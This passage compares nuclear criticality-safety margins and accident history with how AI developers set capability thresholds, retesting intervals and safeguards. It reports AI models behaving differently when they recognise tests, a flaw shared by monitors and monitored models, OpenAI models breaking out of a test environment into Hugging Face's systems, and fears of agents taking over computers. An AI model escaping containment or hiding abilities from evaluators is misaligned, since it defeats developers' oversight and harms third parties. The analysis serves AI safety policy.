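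The upper subcritical limit protects against errors in the calculation, but not against a worker adding too much uranium or a pipe leaking. Designers guard against those events with the double contingency principle, a technical practice in ANSI/ANS-8.1. Under this principle, a design should require "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes" in process conditions before an accident is possible (quoted in American Nuclear Society, 2026).

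The estimated chance of an accident depends heavily on whether its causes are independent. Suppose each of two changes has a one-in-100 chance of happening in a year, and an accident needs both. If they are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. If a fire with a one-in-1,000 chance could also cause both, perhaps by setting off sprinklers and collapsing the rack that keeps containers apart, the total chance is about 11 times as high.

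The double contingency principle is a recommendation, while subcriticality under credible abnormal conditions is a requirement. *An Overview of the 2014 Revision of ANSI/ANS-8.1-2014* explains that the requirement is broader because a single abnormal event can upset several conditions at once. A designer who counts two changed conditions as two contingencies may therefore have protected the plant against only one event.

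Plants have also been too quick to call an event unlikely. The NRC's *NMSS-0021* describes inspections at gaseous diffusion plants, which enriched uranium. Staff there had counted "unlikely events" as one of the two contingencies without specific controls to make those events unlikely.

Designers can set limits through rules for the staff or through the design of the vessel. An administrative limit might require workers to weigh each batch and record it before adding another. It fails if someone misreads a scale or skips a step. An engineered limit might be a tall tank, narrow enough that too many neutrons escape through its sides for the intended solution to go critical, however full the tank or concentrated the solution. ANSI/ANS-8.1 recommends relying on the dimensions of equipment where practicable.

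Engineered limits still depend on assumptions. The tank is safe only for the materials its designers considered, and only if nothing nearby reflects too many neutrons back into it. Its shape gives no protection if the solution leaks or a worker drains it into a wider vessel. But an inspector can check the tank's width with a ruler, and that width doesn't depend on staff following procedures correctly on every shift.

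### What engineers must know before they set a margin

All these calculations need a scale on which distance from danger has a meaning. In criticality safety, that scale is k.

Engineers also need to know how large the program's error is, which they measure by comparing its results with the benchmarks. Without benchmarks, they couldn't tell whether the program was accurate or badly wrong, so they would be guessing that a margin of 0.05 was enough.

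Finally, engineers need a set of benchmark tests comparable to the planned operation. The statistics assume that the operation belongs to the same population as the benchmarks, which the NRC calls the fundamental assumption behind validation. If it doesn't, the calculated uncertainty is a poor guide to how wrong the program could be.

AI researchers have measured the errors in forecasts of pretraining loss, so a developer could put a statistical margin around a new forecast for a similar model. But researchers have measured the errors in very few forecasts of dangerous abilities, and there is no agreed scale for measuring those abilities.

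## What criticality accidents show about staying below a limit

A margin works only if people stay inside it, which is the fifth premise of the argument from critical mass to capability thresholds. Criticality safety has a detailed record of people failing to do so. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 60 accidents between 1945 and 1999. Twenty-two happened in plants that processed uranium or plutonium, where nobody intended a chain reaction, and killed nine people. The other 38 happened in research reactors and critical experiments, where staff meant to approach or reach criticality, and killed twelve. The NCSD Education Committee still counted 60 in 2006.

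Better measurements of the critical point might have prevented an accident if nobody knew where that point was, but they would have made little difference if people knew and crossed it anyway. Many accidents fall between these two cases, because specialists knew how much material was safe but a worker was wrong about how much was in the vessel.

### Accidents in experiments

On August 21, 1945, an experimenter at Los Alamos was working alone, stacking tungsten carbide bricks by hand around a plutonium core. The bricks reflected escaping neutrons back into the core, so each one raised k. As he moved the last brick over the stack, the neutron counters showed that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. He pulled the brick back, but it slipped from his hand and landed in the middle of the stack. He pushed it off at once, but died 28 days later. The counter readings were correct and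 came in time for him to stop, but nothing except his grip was keeping the brick off the stack.

Nine months later, another experimenter used the same core to show several people how to build a critical assembly. He was lowering a beryllium shell over the core, with one edge propped on a screwdriver tip, when the gap closed. He died nine days later, and the seven other people in the room received significant radiation doses. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the assembly had gone only about a tenth of the way from critical to the point where the chain reaction's growth no longer depends on delayed neutrons.

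Neither death resulted from a wrong estimate of the critical point. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (Stratton, 1967), the first edition of the same work, places two early deaths, evidently these, in the "early, rushed" period near the end of the Second World War. But the second death happened at a demonstration well after the war ended.

An unknown threshold played a larger part in an accident at Los Alamos in June 1945. Staff wanted to find the critical mass of enriched uranium surrounded by water and plastic, so they stacked uranium blocks in a plastic box, put the box in a tank and began filling the tank with water. The assembly went critical before the water had covered the box. The box probably leaked, and the water between the blocks slowed the neutrons. The team had no device for stopping the reaction quickly, and the drain valve was 15 feet from the inlet valve. Three people received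 significant doses, but nobody died.

Experimenters later ran such assemblies by remote control. In a foreword to the review by McLaughlin and colleagues, Paxton recalls that operators at Los Alamos worked a quarter of a mile from the assemblies. None of the accidents that happened under this arrangement hurt anyone.

One of these remote accidents, in April 1952, involved a stack of uranium plates. The team had tested nine plates and then ten, and went on to eleven after two people independently miscalculated. The rules required a graph of the inverse count against the number of plates, but nobody had drawn one. McLaughlin and colleagues say such a graph clearly shows that eleven plates were too many. The machine pulled the stack apart automatically, nobody received any radiation, and the plates were undamaged.

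The team therefore had the measurements that would have located the critical point, but didn't plot them. Having two people do the calculation didn't prevent the error, because both got it wrong. Distance protected the operators from all these mistakes.

But it could do so only while people stayed away, and experimenters still had to build and adjust assemblies by hand. In April 1968, two specialists at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet nuclear research centre, stayed late on a Friday to repeat that day's experiment with one change. They filled an empty space in the middle of the uranium with a ball of polyethylene, a plastic that slows neutrons. The senior specialist expected this to have little effect. They also left the lower half of the reflector too high, forgot to switch a warning instrument back on, and worked without the third specialist the rules required in the control room.

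The assembly went supercritical as the two men lowered the upper half of the reflector, and both later died. Before his death, the senior specialist wrote in the log that the polyethylene's contribution "exceeded the expected magnitude". Investigators blamed overconfidence and haste, and noted that both men had theatre tickets for that evening. The centre already had a rule that "every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical".

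In February 1971, a team at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow had found that replacing an iron reflector with a beryllium one made little difference to one arrangement of fuel rods. The supervisor wrongly assumed that the same would be true of a new arrangement and had no calculation done for it. The difference was about twelve times as large in the new arrangement. The supervisor started filling the tank with water before the rest of the crew arrived, and the assembly went critical about 50 times before someone cut the power to the pump. The supervisor and a visiting scientist were seriously injured.

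In June 1997, an experimenter at Sarov, another Russian nuclear research centre, tried to rebuild an assembly from a successful 1972 experiment. He copied the dimensions from the old logbook but got one digit wrong, which made the copper reflector 60 millimetres too wide. He also broke the safety rules by working alone and not completing the required paperwork. The machine could bring the two halves of an assembly together by remote control, with the operator behind about three metres of concrete, but he had to build each half by hand. As he was placing a copper shell, it dropped onto the lower half and the assembly went supercritical, killing him within three days.

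Almost 52 years after the first Los Alamos death, another expert working alone died because a piece of reflector fell. Physicists knew far more about critical assemblies by then, and he had the record of a safe assembly in front of him.

### Mistakes about what was in the vessel

Workers in processing plants are usually not experts in the physics, and they often stand within arm's reach of material that could go critical. They depend on labels, logs and laboratory results to know what they are handling.

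In July 1964, the plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, which recovered highly enriched uranium from scrap, had been open for four months. The process left traces of uranium in a used solvent, and workers recovered the traces by shaking the solvent with a washing solution in narrow bottles. This was tedious, so a supervisor let an operator use a much wider tank on condition that the solvent contained very little uranium. The plant's licence didn't cover washing the solvent by any method, and the regulator had not visited since the plant opened.

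On July 23, workers cleared a blocked line and drained the liquid into bottles identical to those that held the solvent. The liquid contained hundreds of times as much uranium as the solvent, and they labelled the bottles accordingly. The next evening, an operator asked whether to wash some solvent, and the supervisor said there was no need. The operator went ahead anyway, but picked up one of the bottles from the blocked line by mistake and poured it into the wide tank. The excursion threw about a fifth of the liquid out of the tank, and the operator died 49 hours later. The bottle's correct label was lying on the floor near his cart.

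An hour and a half after the accident, the plant superintendent and the shift supervisor went in to drain the tank. The superintendent switched off the stirrer, and the swirling liquid settled into a different shape and went supercritical again. Nobody noticed this second excursion because the alarm was still sounding from the first. Investigators inferred it from the two men's doses, which were much higher than their movements could explain.

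In December 1965, the laboratory at Mayak, a Soviet plant that processed plutonium and uranium, gave an operator the uranium content of the wrong batch. One glovebox there handled residues that usually contained less than 1 percent uranium, but batch 1726 contained 44 percent. A supervisor had already broken the rules by sending it through furnaces meant for weak residues. The laboratory had recorded the correct figure but hadn't passed it on. When the operator telephoned to ask for it, the laboratory gave the figure for batch 1826, which was 0.32 percent. The operator then loaded five kilograms of batch 1726 into a vessel, believing that it contained about 16 grams of uranium, when it contained more than seven times the vessel's limit.

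The limit was sound, and the operator thought the load was far below it. The vessel went critical 11 times, but the operator left when the nearest alarm first sounded, and nobody received a large dose.

A second check doesn't always catch an error. At the Siberian Chemical Combine in January 1963, a supervisor misread a laboratory result and recorded a tenth of the true uranium content. An operator later telephoned for a sample result that should have exposed the mistake, but the laboratory gave the result for a different vessel, whose solution happened to be ten times weaker. The check therefore seemed to confirm the wrong figure, and the supervisor of the next shift relied on that figure and added more uranium.

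AI developers could make a similar mistake. Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview had the same name, so staff could have relied on the older version's test results and underestimated the newer one, even if they knew exactly what level of capability was dangerous.

### When people knew the limit and exceeded it

The early accidents at Mayak come closest to having been caused by a lack of knowledge. When a vessel of plutonium solution went critical there in March 1953, the two operators had no training in criticality safety and didn't realise what had happened. They finished their shift without telling anyone. Two days later one of them fell ill, and he eventually lost both legs.

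But the plant already had a written limit for each vessel. The shift's plan would have put about a quarter more plutonium into the vessel than the limit allowed, and an unrecorded earlier transfer raised the total further. Two of the other vessels that the plant required to stay empty were also in use.

After a second accident in 1957, Mayak set up a small experiment to measure the critical point in vessels like its own, because Soviet engineers had relied only on calculations. The experimenters added uranium solution to a tank, counted neutrons and used the inverse multiplication method. On January 2, 1958, they finished a measurement and began draining the tank into narrow bottles, a slow step that the procedure required. Once they judged that the remaining solution was far from critical, they unbolted the tank, and three of them lifted it to pour out the rest.

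The bodies of three of the experimenters reflected neutrons back into the solution, which also changed shape as the tank moved. The solution went supercritical, and all three died within a week. A fourth experimenter, standing two and a half metres away, survived but later went blind. The team was knowledgeable and had just measured the critical point, but with the tank bolted to a stand and nobody touching it. The plant abandoned the experiments.

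Other people at Mayak hid or tried to undo a breach of the rules. In December 1960, a vessel held 70 percent more plutonium than its limit allowed, and a shift engineer altered the log to show exactly the permitted amount. The engineer then broke the rules again by adding more plutonium at the next stage, and the solution went critical on December 5.

In December 1968, a sample suggested that a tank was 20 percent over its limit. The shift supervisor tried to correct this by having operators siphon off a layer of plutonium-rich solvent and pour it into a vessel of an unsafe shape. The solution went critical as it was being poured, and one operator lost both legs and a hand.

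The supervisor later tricked a radiation officer into leaving the area, went back in alone and apparently tried to empty the vessel. This caused a larger excursion, and he died about a month later. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute at least one fatal accident, probably this one, to a supervisor's anxiety to get back within the limits before management found out. They recommend policies that put less weight on punishment and encourage staff to report such problems. AI developers who find that a model has passed a threshold could face the same temptation to fix the problem without reporting it.

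For some accidents, McLaughlin and colleagues report no broken rule. At Windscale in Britain in 1970, plutonium solution flowed through a vessel whose outlet had a deep U-shaped trap to stop contamination from flowing back. The trap also held back some solvent that had got into the vessel and floated on top of the solution. Each batch left a little plutonium in the solvent for months, perhaps as long as two years, until the vessel briefly went critical. The staff had believed that their controls were very effective, and no batch was large enough to go critical by itself. McLaughlin and colleagues cite the case to show that calculating the probability of an accident in a specific process is impractical.

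### Whether better knowledge would have prevented the accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues reconstructed 21 of the 22 processing accidents and compared each with measured critical conditions. Eighteen agreed with the measurements. In the other three, the reported amount of material seemed too small to go critical. Neutrons reflected from the surroundings could explain the difference in two cases, and in the third the amount was very uncertain. They also found that no processing accident had revealed new physics, and that nobody had attributed one to a criticality analyst's faulty calculation.

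An engineer who had the data available in 2000 and knew what was in the vessels could therefore have predicted most of these accidents. People at the plants may not have been able to at the time, because compilations of critical data began to appear only in the late 1950s and the first national standards followed in the mid-1960s. Six of the 22 accidents happened before 1960, so a lack of data may have contributed to some of them, as it probably did at Mayak. The other 16 happened after compilations had begun to appear, but some operators may not have seen them.

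More training would have helped many of those operators. But the people who died at Chelyabinsk-70 and Sarov, and in the Mayak experiment, were specialists. The accidents support the limited conclusion that knowing a threshold well did not by itself keep people below it.

A list of accidents can't show how often such knowledge worked, because it leaves out every shift on which nothing went wrong. Stratton also left out near misses, which might have shown how often people noticed a mistake in time. None of the 22 processing accidents happened in storage or transport, which is some evidence that people can reliably stay below a limit. Storage is a simple operation, and transport rules require more layers of protection than would be practical in a working plant. All but one of the 22 accidents involved solutions or wet mixtures, which are easy to spill, concentrate or pour into the wrong vessel.

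### Changes and restarts

McLaughlin and colleagues found that every processing accident had several causes. We should expect this wherever designers followed the double contingency principle, which is meant to prevent any single failure from causing an accident. Equipment failure was a minor factor or played no part. Human decisions, including those of managers and regulators, mattered in every case.

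Many of the accidents happened during unusual work. At Oak Ridge in June 1958, one part of a uranium plant had restarted after a stocktaking while workers were still testing another part for leaks, and uranium solution flowed into a drum meant for water. An accident at Los Alamos that December happened during a stocktaking, late on the last working day before New Year. A plant in Idaho had an accident in January 1961, on its fifth day of operation after being shut down for almost a year.

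The plant at Electrostal in Russia had been turning uranium with 2 percent enrichment into oxide, and in October 1965 it switched to 6.5 percent to supply two new reactors at a nuclear power station. Enrichment is the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions most readily, so a smaller amount of the new material could go critical. The staff understood this and spent three days cleaning the equipment. They also planned to add a third filter to keep oxide dust out of the vacuum system.

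The staff restarted without the third filter. At some point the first filter went missing and the second came loose, so dust collected in the vacuum system's water. The rules required a water sample on every shift, which would have revealed the dust, but nobody took one for 12 days, with four shifts a day. The vessel then went critical, though nobody was seriously hurt. Better knowledge of the new threshold would have changed little, because the staff already knew they needed extra protection and hadn't finished installing it.

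McLaughlin and colleagues warn that there are too few accidents to support strong conclusions about unusual work. They also don't say how much of the plants' time went on such work, so nobody can calculate how much riskier it was than routine work, if at all. If it was riskier, that is a concern for AI developers, who change their data and training methods with almost every model, so little of their work would count as routine at a plant.

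### Why accidents became rarer

Around 1960, the United States and Russia each had about one accident a year at their processing plants. McLaughlin and colleagues put the later rate at about one every ten years. They list six accidents from 1966 to 1999, three in Russia and one each in the United States, Britain and Japan. Their later rate is therefore about right for Russia alone, but worldwide there was an accident roughly every six years.

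McLaughlin and colleagues credit the improvement to safer vessels, specialist staff, new standards and more attention from senior managers. Before Russia's first accident, nearly all its processing vessels had unsafe shapes, because these allowed higher production. By 1968 Russian plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them. The timing fits this explanation, but several things changed at once, and McLaughlin and colleagues don't compare the number of accidents with the amount of material processed. Still, it is easy to see why safer vessels would help, since a safe shape works even when a label or laboratory result is wrong.

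Designers needed to know the critical point to decide how narrow a tank had to be. This knowledge probably did more good in the design of the equipment than in the instructions to its users. But workers can still bypass safe equipment, as they did at Tokaimura, Japan, in September 1999.

The fuel company JCO was preparing uranium solution there for an experimental reactor. Its licence required workers to put the solution in storage columns of a safe shape. The columns were awkward to use because the tap for filling product containers was only about ten centimetres above the floor. The company had already departed from the licence by having workers dissolve the uranium in open steel buckets, which saved about an hour. Three operators went further and poured the solution into a wide vessel that had a stirrer and was much easier to empty.

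The plant limited the amount of uranium in each batch, and the operators kept to that limit. But they poured one batch after another into the same vessel, and it went critical near the end of the seventh. The same volume of solution would have been far below critical in the columns. Two of the operators died, and the third received a serious dose.

McLaughlin and colleagues list poor understanding of criticality at every level of the company and pressure to work more efficiently among the likely causes. Another likely cause was that neither the company nor the regulator believed such an accident could happen, so they didn't review the procedures and equipment properly. The plant had no criticality alarm system, and other nuclear sites had to supply neutron detectors. Its licence stated that a criticality accident was not a credible event, although 21 had already happened at processing plants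 in three other countries.

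## Margins in AI developers' safety frameworks

A criticality engineer states a margin as a distance from k = 1. AI developers have no such scale, and since 2023 they have stated their margins in computing power, months, test scores and degrees of confidence. A margin covers an error only if it is at least as large as the error, and the two are hard to compare in most of these units.

### Retesting intervals

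The first safety frameworks set an interval between tests for dangerous abilities, so that developers would test a model again before further training could change it too much. Companies measured the change partly in effective computing power, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware. Training a model with twice as many operations and a method twice as efficient uses four times as much effective computing power.

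| Framework | Test again when effective computing power has grown | Or after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation |

If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, it would double in under four months, quadruple in about seven and increase sixfold in about nine. The interval was meant to cover this growth. Unlike criticality analysts, who use benchmarks, none of the companies derived its figure from a record of past errors. Anthropic said in 2024 that it counted six months in calendar time because it had no better measure of what fine-tuning and elicitation added.

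Retesting helps only if the alert threshold is far enough below the dangerous level. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and its score can rise by 15 points before the next round, the alert threshold has to be 65 or below. Google DeepMind's framework includes early-warning tests, each with an alert threshold below the dangerous level. The framework does not specify the gap, but the company says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up.

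When a model reaches an alert threshold, DeepMind assesses how close it is to the dangerous level and draws up a response plan. It did so in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one level of cyber ability but DeepMind judged that it had not reached the level itself. Anthropic's 2024 policy was stricter in requiring stronger safeguards for any model that reached a threshold. If Anthropic couldn't provide them or an adequate temporary substitute, it had to restrict the model.

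### How much better elicitation can add

One of the errors these intervals had to cover is the improvement a model can gain after training from techniques such as better prompts, software tools and fine-tuning. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed such techniques in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement as each one. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Applying them usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

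Most of these gains from elicitation are larger than the factor of four in Anthropic's retesting interval. A model that tests just below an alarm set a factor of four below the danger point would pass that point, with no further pretraining, if someone later gave it tools worth a factor of five. By contrast, the NRC's minimum margin of 0.02 in k is at least as large as the known faults in criticality programs.

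The comparison is a little unfair to the developers. Good testers already use the best techniques they know, so only later discoveries use up the margin. The survey also measured gains on particular benchmarks, though other measurements show large effects too. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Post-Training Enhancements* (2024) found that OpenAI's later training of GPT-4 had raised its score on agent tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own improvements to the agent's tools added another 8 points, which could be due to chance.

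People can also get more from a model by letting it work longer. On AISI's simulated networks, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with more money than the testers would therefore get more out of the same model.

A model may also do worse in a test than in real use, for example because it recognises the test and behaves differently. Repeating the test doesn't help, because every repetition has the same error. Criticality analysts find this kind of bias with benchmarks. AI researchers can do something similar only with models whose true ability they know, such as models they have trained to hide a skill. Anthropic accepts that models' awareness of being tested partly undermines its assessments of their behaviour, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's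 August 2026 report. Mowshowitz replies that it would undermine them far more if the model were dangerously misaligned, meaning that it worked against its developers' intentions.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Developers have dealt with these errors partly by acting on weaker evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans by people with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and plans by people who also had the model scored 63 percent, or 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement would mean significant extra risk and that 2.8 times or less would mean little. The result was below both figures, but Anthropic thought it was close enough that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.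 The trial could not have shown a fivefold improvement, because a perfect score would have been only four times the 25 percent average.

OpenAI has used the same principle. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. On August 7, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical. At the same time, it paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

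Like ANSI/ANS-8.1, this puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. But that standard applies before a process starts, whereas OpenAI asked the question about a model it had already trained to that level. The 25 days between the two announcements gave OpenAI time to prepare safeguards, but Astra had probably passed the threshold before the first announcement.

By then OpenAI had decided to rewrite the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the document dated from December 2023 and that the company thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first changes. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had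 rated Sol at High, so monitoring starts with a model rated below Critical. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models.

OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested smaller-scale models to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked. This is the closest measure in these frameworks to a criticality experiment. But OpenAI gave no formula for extending the small results to the large run, so staff have to judge when they have enough evidence. In late September, the company proposed that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any run of this kind. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

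### Tests that have reached their ceiling

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. A saturated test can't measure ability beyond its maximum score, so it can't show how far a model is from a threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that its task-based tests no longer capture gains in ability.

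Anthropic had already replaced such tests with judgement in its February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of the company's tests of autonomy were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The survey's most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

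The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. A criticality analyst would not approve a plant's operation knowing only that the chance of an accident was under 50 percent.

Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model. One of them never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could make the model look weaker than it was.

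METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but most of it became available only after release, so no developer could use it to set a margin beforehand.

METR's independence was also limited because Anthropic could veto publication during this pilot, although Anthropic made no redactions. For a separate review of the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's report.

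A developer can also compare a new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 based its overall conclusion about dangerous abilities on the finding that the model didn't exceed the company's most capable existing one. Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) stated which later models its assessment also covered, much as a criticality safety analyst states an area of applicability.

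With these comparisons, a developer does not have to locate the threshold each time. But analysts know the true k of a criticality benchmark, whereas Anthropic has only judged its reference model to be acceptably safe. Any error in that judgement carries over to every model compared with it.

### A threshold measured in pace

Anthropic no longer bases its policy on a fourfold rise in computing power. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February 24, consists mainly of recommendations for the industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safeguards, and rules for risk reports and outside reviews of them. The February *Risk Report* (2026) set an interval of three to six months between reports.

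Anthropic's threshold for AI research is now a doubling of the pace of progress, counting only the speed-up that AI itself causes. Anthropic treats this doubling as a possible early warning of a much greater danger. That danger is a year in which feedback produces an effective scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times, according to the August report as quoted by Mowshowitz. The margin is the gap between the doubling and that scale-up.

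The gap between the warning and the dangerous range may be smaller than it looks. Suppose effective computing power normally grows tenfold a year. At double that pace, two years of progress would happen in one, a hundredfold increase. Triple the pace would produce a thousandfold increase, and ten times the pace a ten-billionfold increase. Progress that had already doubled in speed would therefore need to speed up by only another 50% to reach the bottom of the dangerous range. Anthropic's reasoning doesn't show why the warning should come at double the normal pace rather than 1.5 times.

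Measuring the pace is also difficult. Anthropic's index gives two estimates of the speed-up, depending on where the trend line bends, and they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The company could still conclude that it hadn't crossed the threshold, because it credited the jump to Mythos Preview to its staff and not to AI. The decision therefore depended on a judgement about what caused the jump, which can't be determined from test scores.

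Anthropic also has a newer test, CoBench, which asks models to find the root cause of problems that its staff have solved. The company thinks a score of 85 percent would indicate a model that could fully replace its researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, and Mythos 5, a similar model, scored 50.3. An unreleased internal model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, scored 62.8. The margin is therefore about 22 points, with the advantage that anyone can see it shrink. The weakness is that no model has ever replaced the researchers, so nobody can check whether that happens at 85 percent or at 70.

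Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to complete by the time its models reach the threshold. They include logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching the logs for problems, and an internal team that finds more ways around the company's safeguards than its outside bug-hunters do. Mowshowitz thinks even the full list would not be enough.

Mowshowitz also expects any leading developer to reword a threshold that a model has crossed without seeming dangerous, and to act on a danger that its thresholds have missed. Anthropic reworded its thresholds in the August report, and its threshold for new biological weapons now covers only models that could stand in for scarce human experts. This flexibility protects the public when a developer has put a threshold in the wrong place, but it also weakens the original promise to decide on the response before anyone had a product waiting for release.

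### Barriers that can fail together

Criticality engineers use barriers as well as a calculated margin, and AI developers also add barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's use of sandboxes to contain models during research, close monitoring when staff begin to use them, and defences against misuse after release. Under the double contingency principle, such barriers count as separate only if no single event can disable them together.

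In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Monitoring might have caught them, but OpenAI had not switched it on for that work. According to Constantin, Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If staff choose safeguards based on an estimate of a model's ability, an underestimate removes the safeguards along with the margin. Few AI safeguards are like a tank whose shape keeps it safe without relying on such estimates.

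The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The February report had rated the risk as very low during that period, and in August Anthropic raised the rating to low. The first rating was too low because Anthropic had counted on a safeguard that was partly missing, not because it had underestimated the models' capabilities.

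Several parts of the August report's argument about misaligned models also share a weak point. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from such models from very low to low. One of its main claims is that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Its main automated monitors are themselves Claude models, which read the reasoning that other Claude models write out. A flaw shared by all Claude models could therefore make a model dangerous and also stop its monitor from detecting the danger, just as a single fire can both set off the sprinklers and collapse the storage rack.

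### Rules from outside the companies

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to the structure of a criticality margin. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it defines risk tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and adds a safety margin before deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

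The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, errors in the assessment, and people getting around the safeguards. On assessment errors, the Code mentions weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A record of past accuracy, which criticality analysts call the bias, would be the most useful figure a developer could publish. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so each developer proposes and justifies its own.

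If a model's risks are unacceptable, the developer must reduce them before going ahead, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The developer must also act if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, so it can't wait until the margin is gone.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the European and Californian rules. It has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. METR (2025) drew on the Code to write a sample framework for an imaginary developer, and left some sections for companies to complete.

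Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, also recommend margins in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They were responding to a promise that leading developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies agreed to define the level at which risks become intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

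The Berkeley researchers want thresholds set far enough below the intolerable level to allow for errors in estimating risks and judging safeguards. They also prefer a good threshold now, based on limited data, to a perfect one later. This is sensible when models improve every few months, but it makes the margin more important, because a threshold based on limited data is more likely to be wrong. Like the Code, they leave others to decide how large the margin should be.

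### The view from established safety engineering

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby compared AI safety frameworks with practice in their own field, which is showing that critical systems such as aircraft flight controls are safe. They worry that developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack theories that could justify the confidence they need.

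Anthropic's missing filters illustrate the first concern. Nobody could have found that gap by testing the model, because the fault lay in how the company connected the model to its safeguards. The ratings "low" and "very low" illustrate the second, since neither comes with a probability.

The lack of theory is the hardest problem to fix. If a system passes 300 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. To show with the same confidence, by trials alone, that it fails less than once in a billion trials, they would need about three billion without a failure. Aircraft engineers reach such confidence with far fewer tests because they understand the design well enough to infer from those tests how it will behave in other cases. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that methods suited to everyday systems don't become rigorous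 enough for critical ones just because people apply more of them.

They recommend assurance cases, which are structured arguments from evidence to a safety claim, with reviewers actively looking for ways the argument could be wrong. OpenAI has adopted a similar goal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such arguments "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

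Criticality safety doesn't meet the aviation standard either, since plants operate without a calculated probability of an accident. But their engineers know which changes can raise k, and they can build vessels that stay safe when an estimate is wrong. AI developers also lack such a probability, and they have much less of the knowledge that lets plants operate without one.

### Limiting the rate of progress

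All these margins require a developer to know roughly where the danger begins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) proposes limiting how fast AI improves instead. His reasons are that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident showed what a badly aligned group of AI agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over enough computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

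The September essay proposes three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run and its 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones are small limits of this kind.

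Limiting the pace of capability gains reduces how far a developer overshoots a threshold it hasn't located. If a company takes three months to notice a dangerous ability and respond, its models will have gained about 4 points on Epoch's index at the recent rate, or about 2 points at half that rate. TU Dresden's 10-millimetre cap on each move of the reactor core serves a similar purpose.

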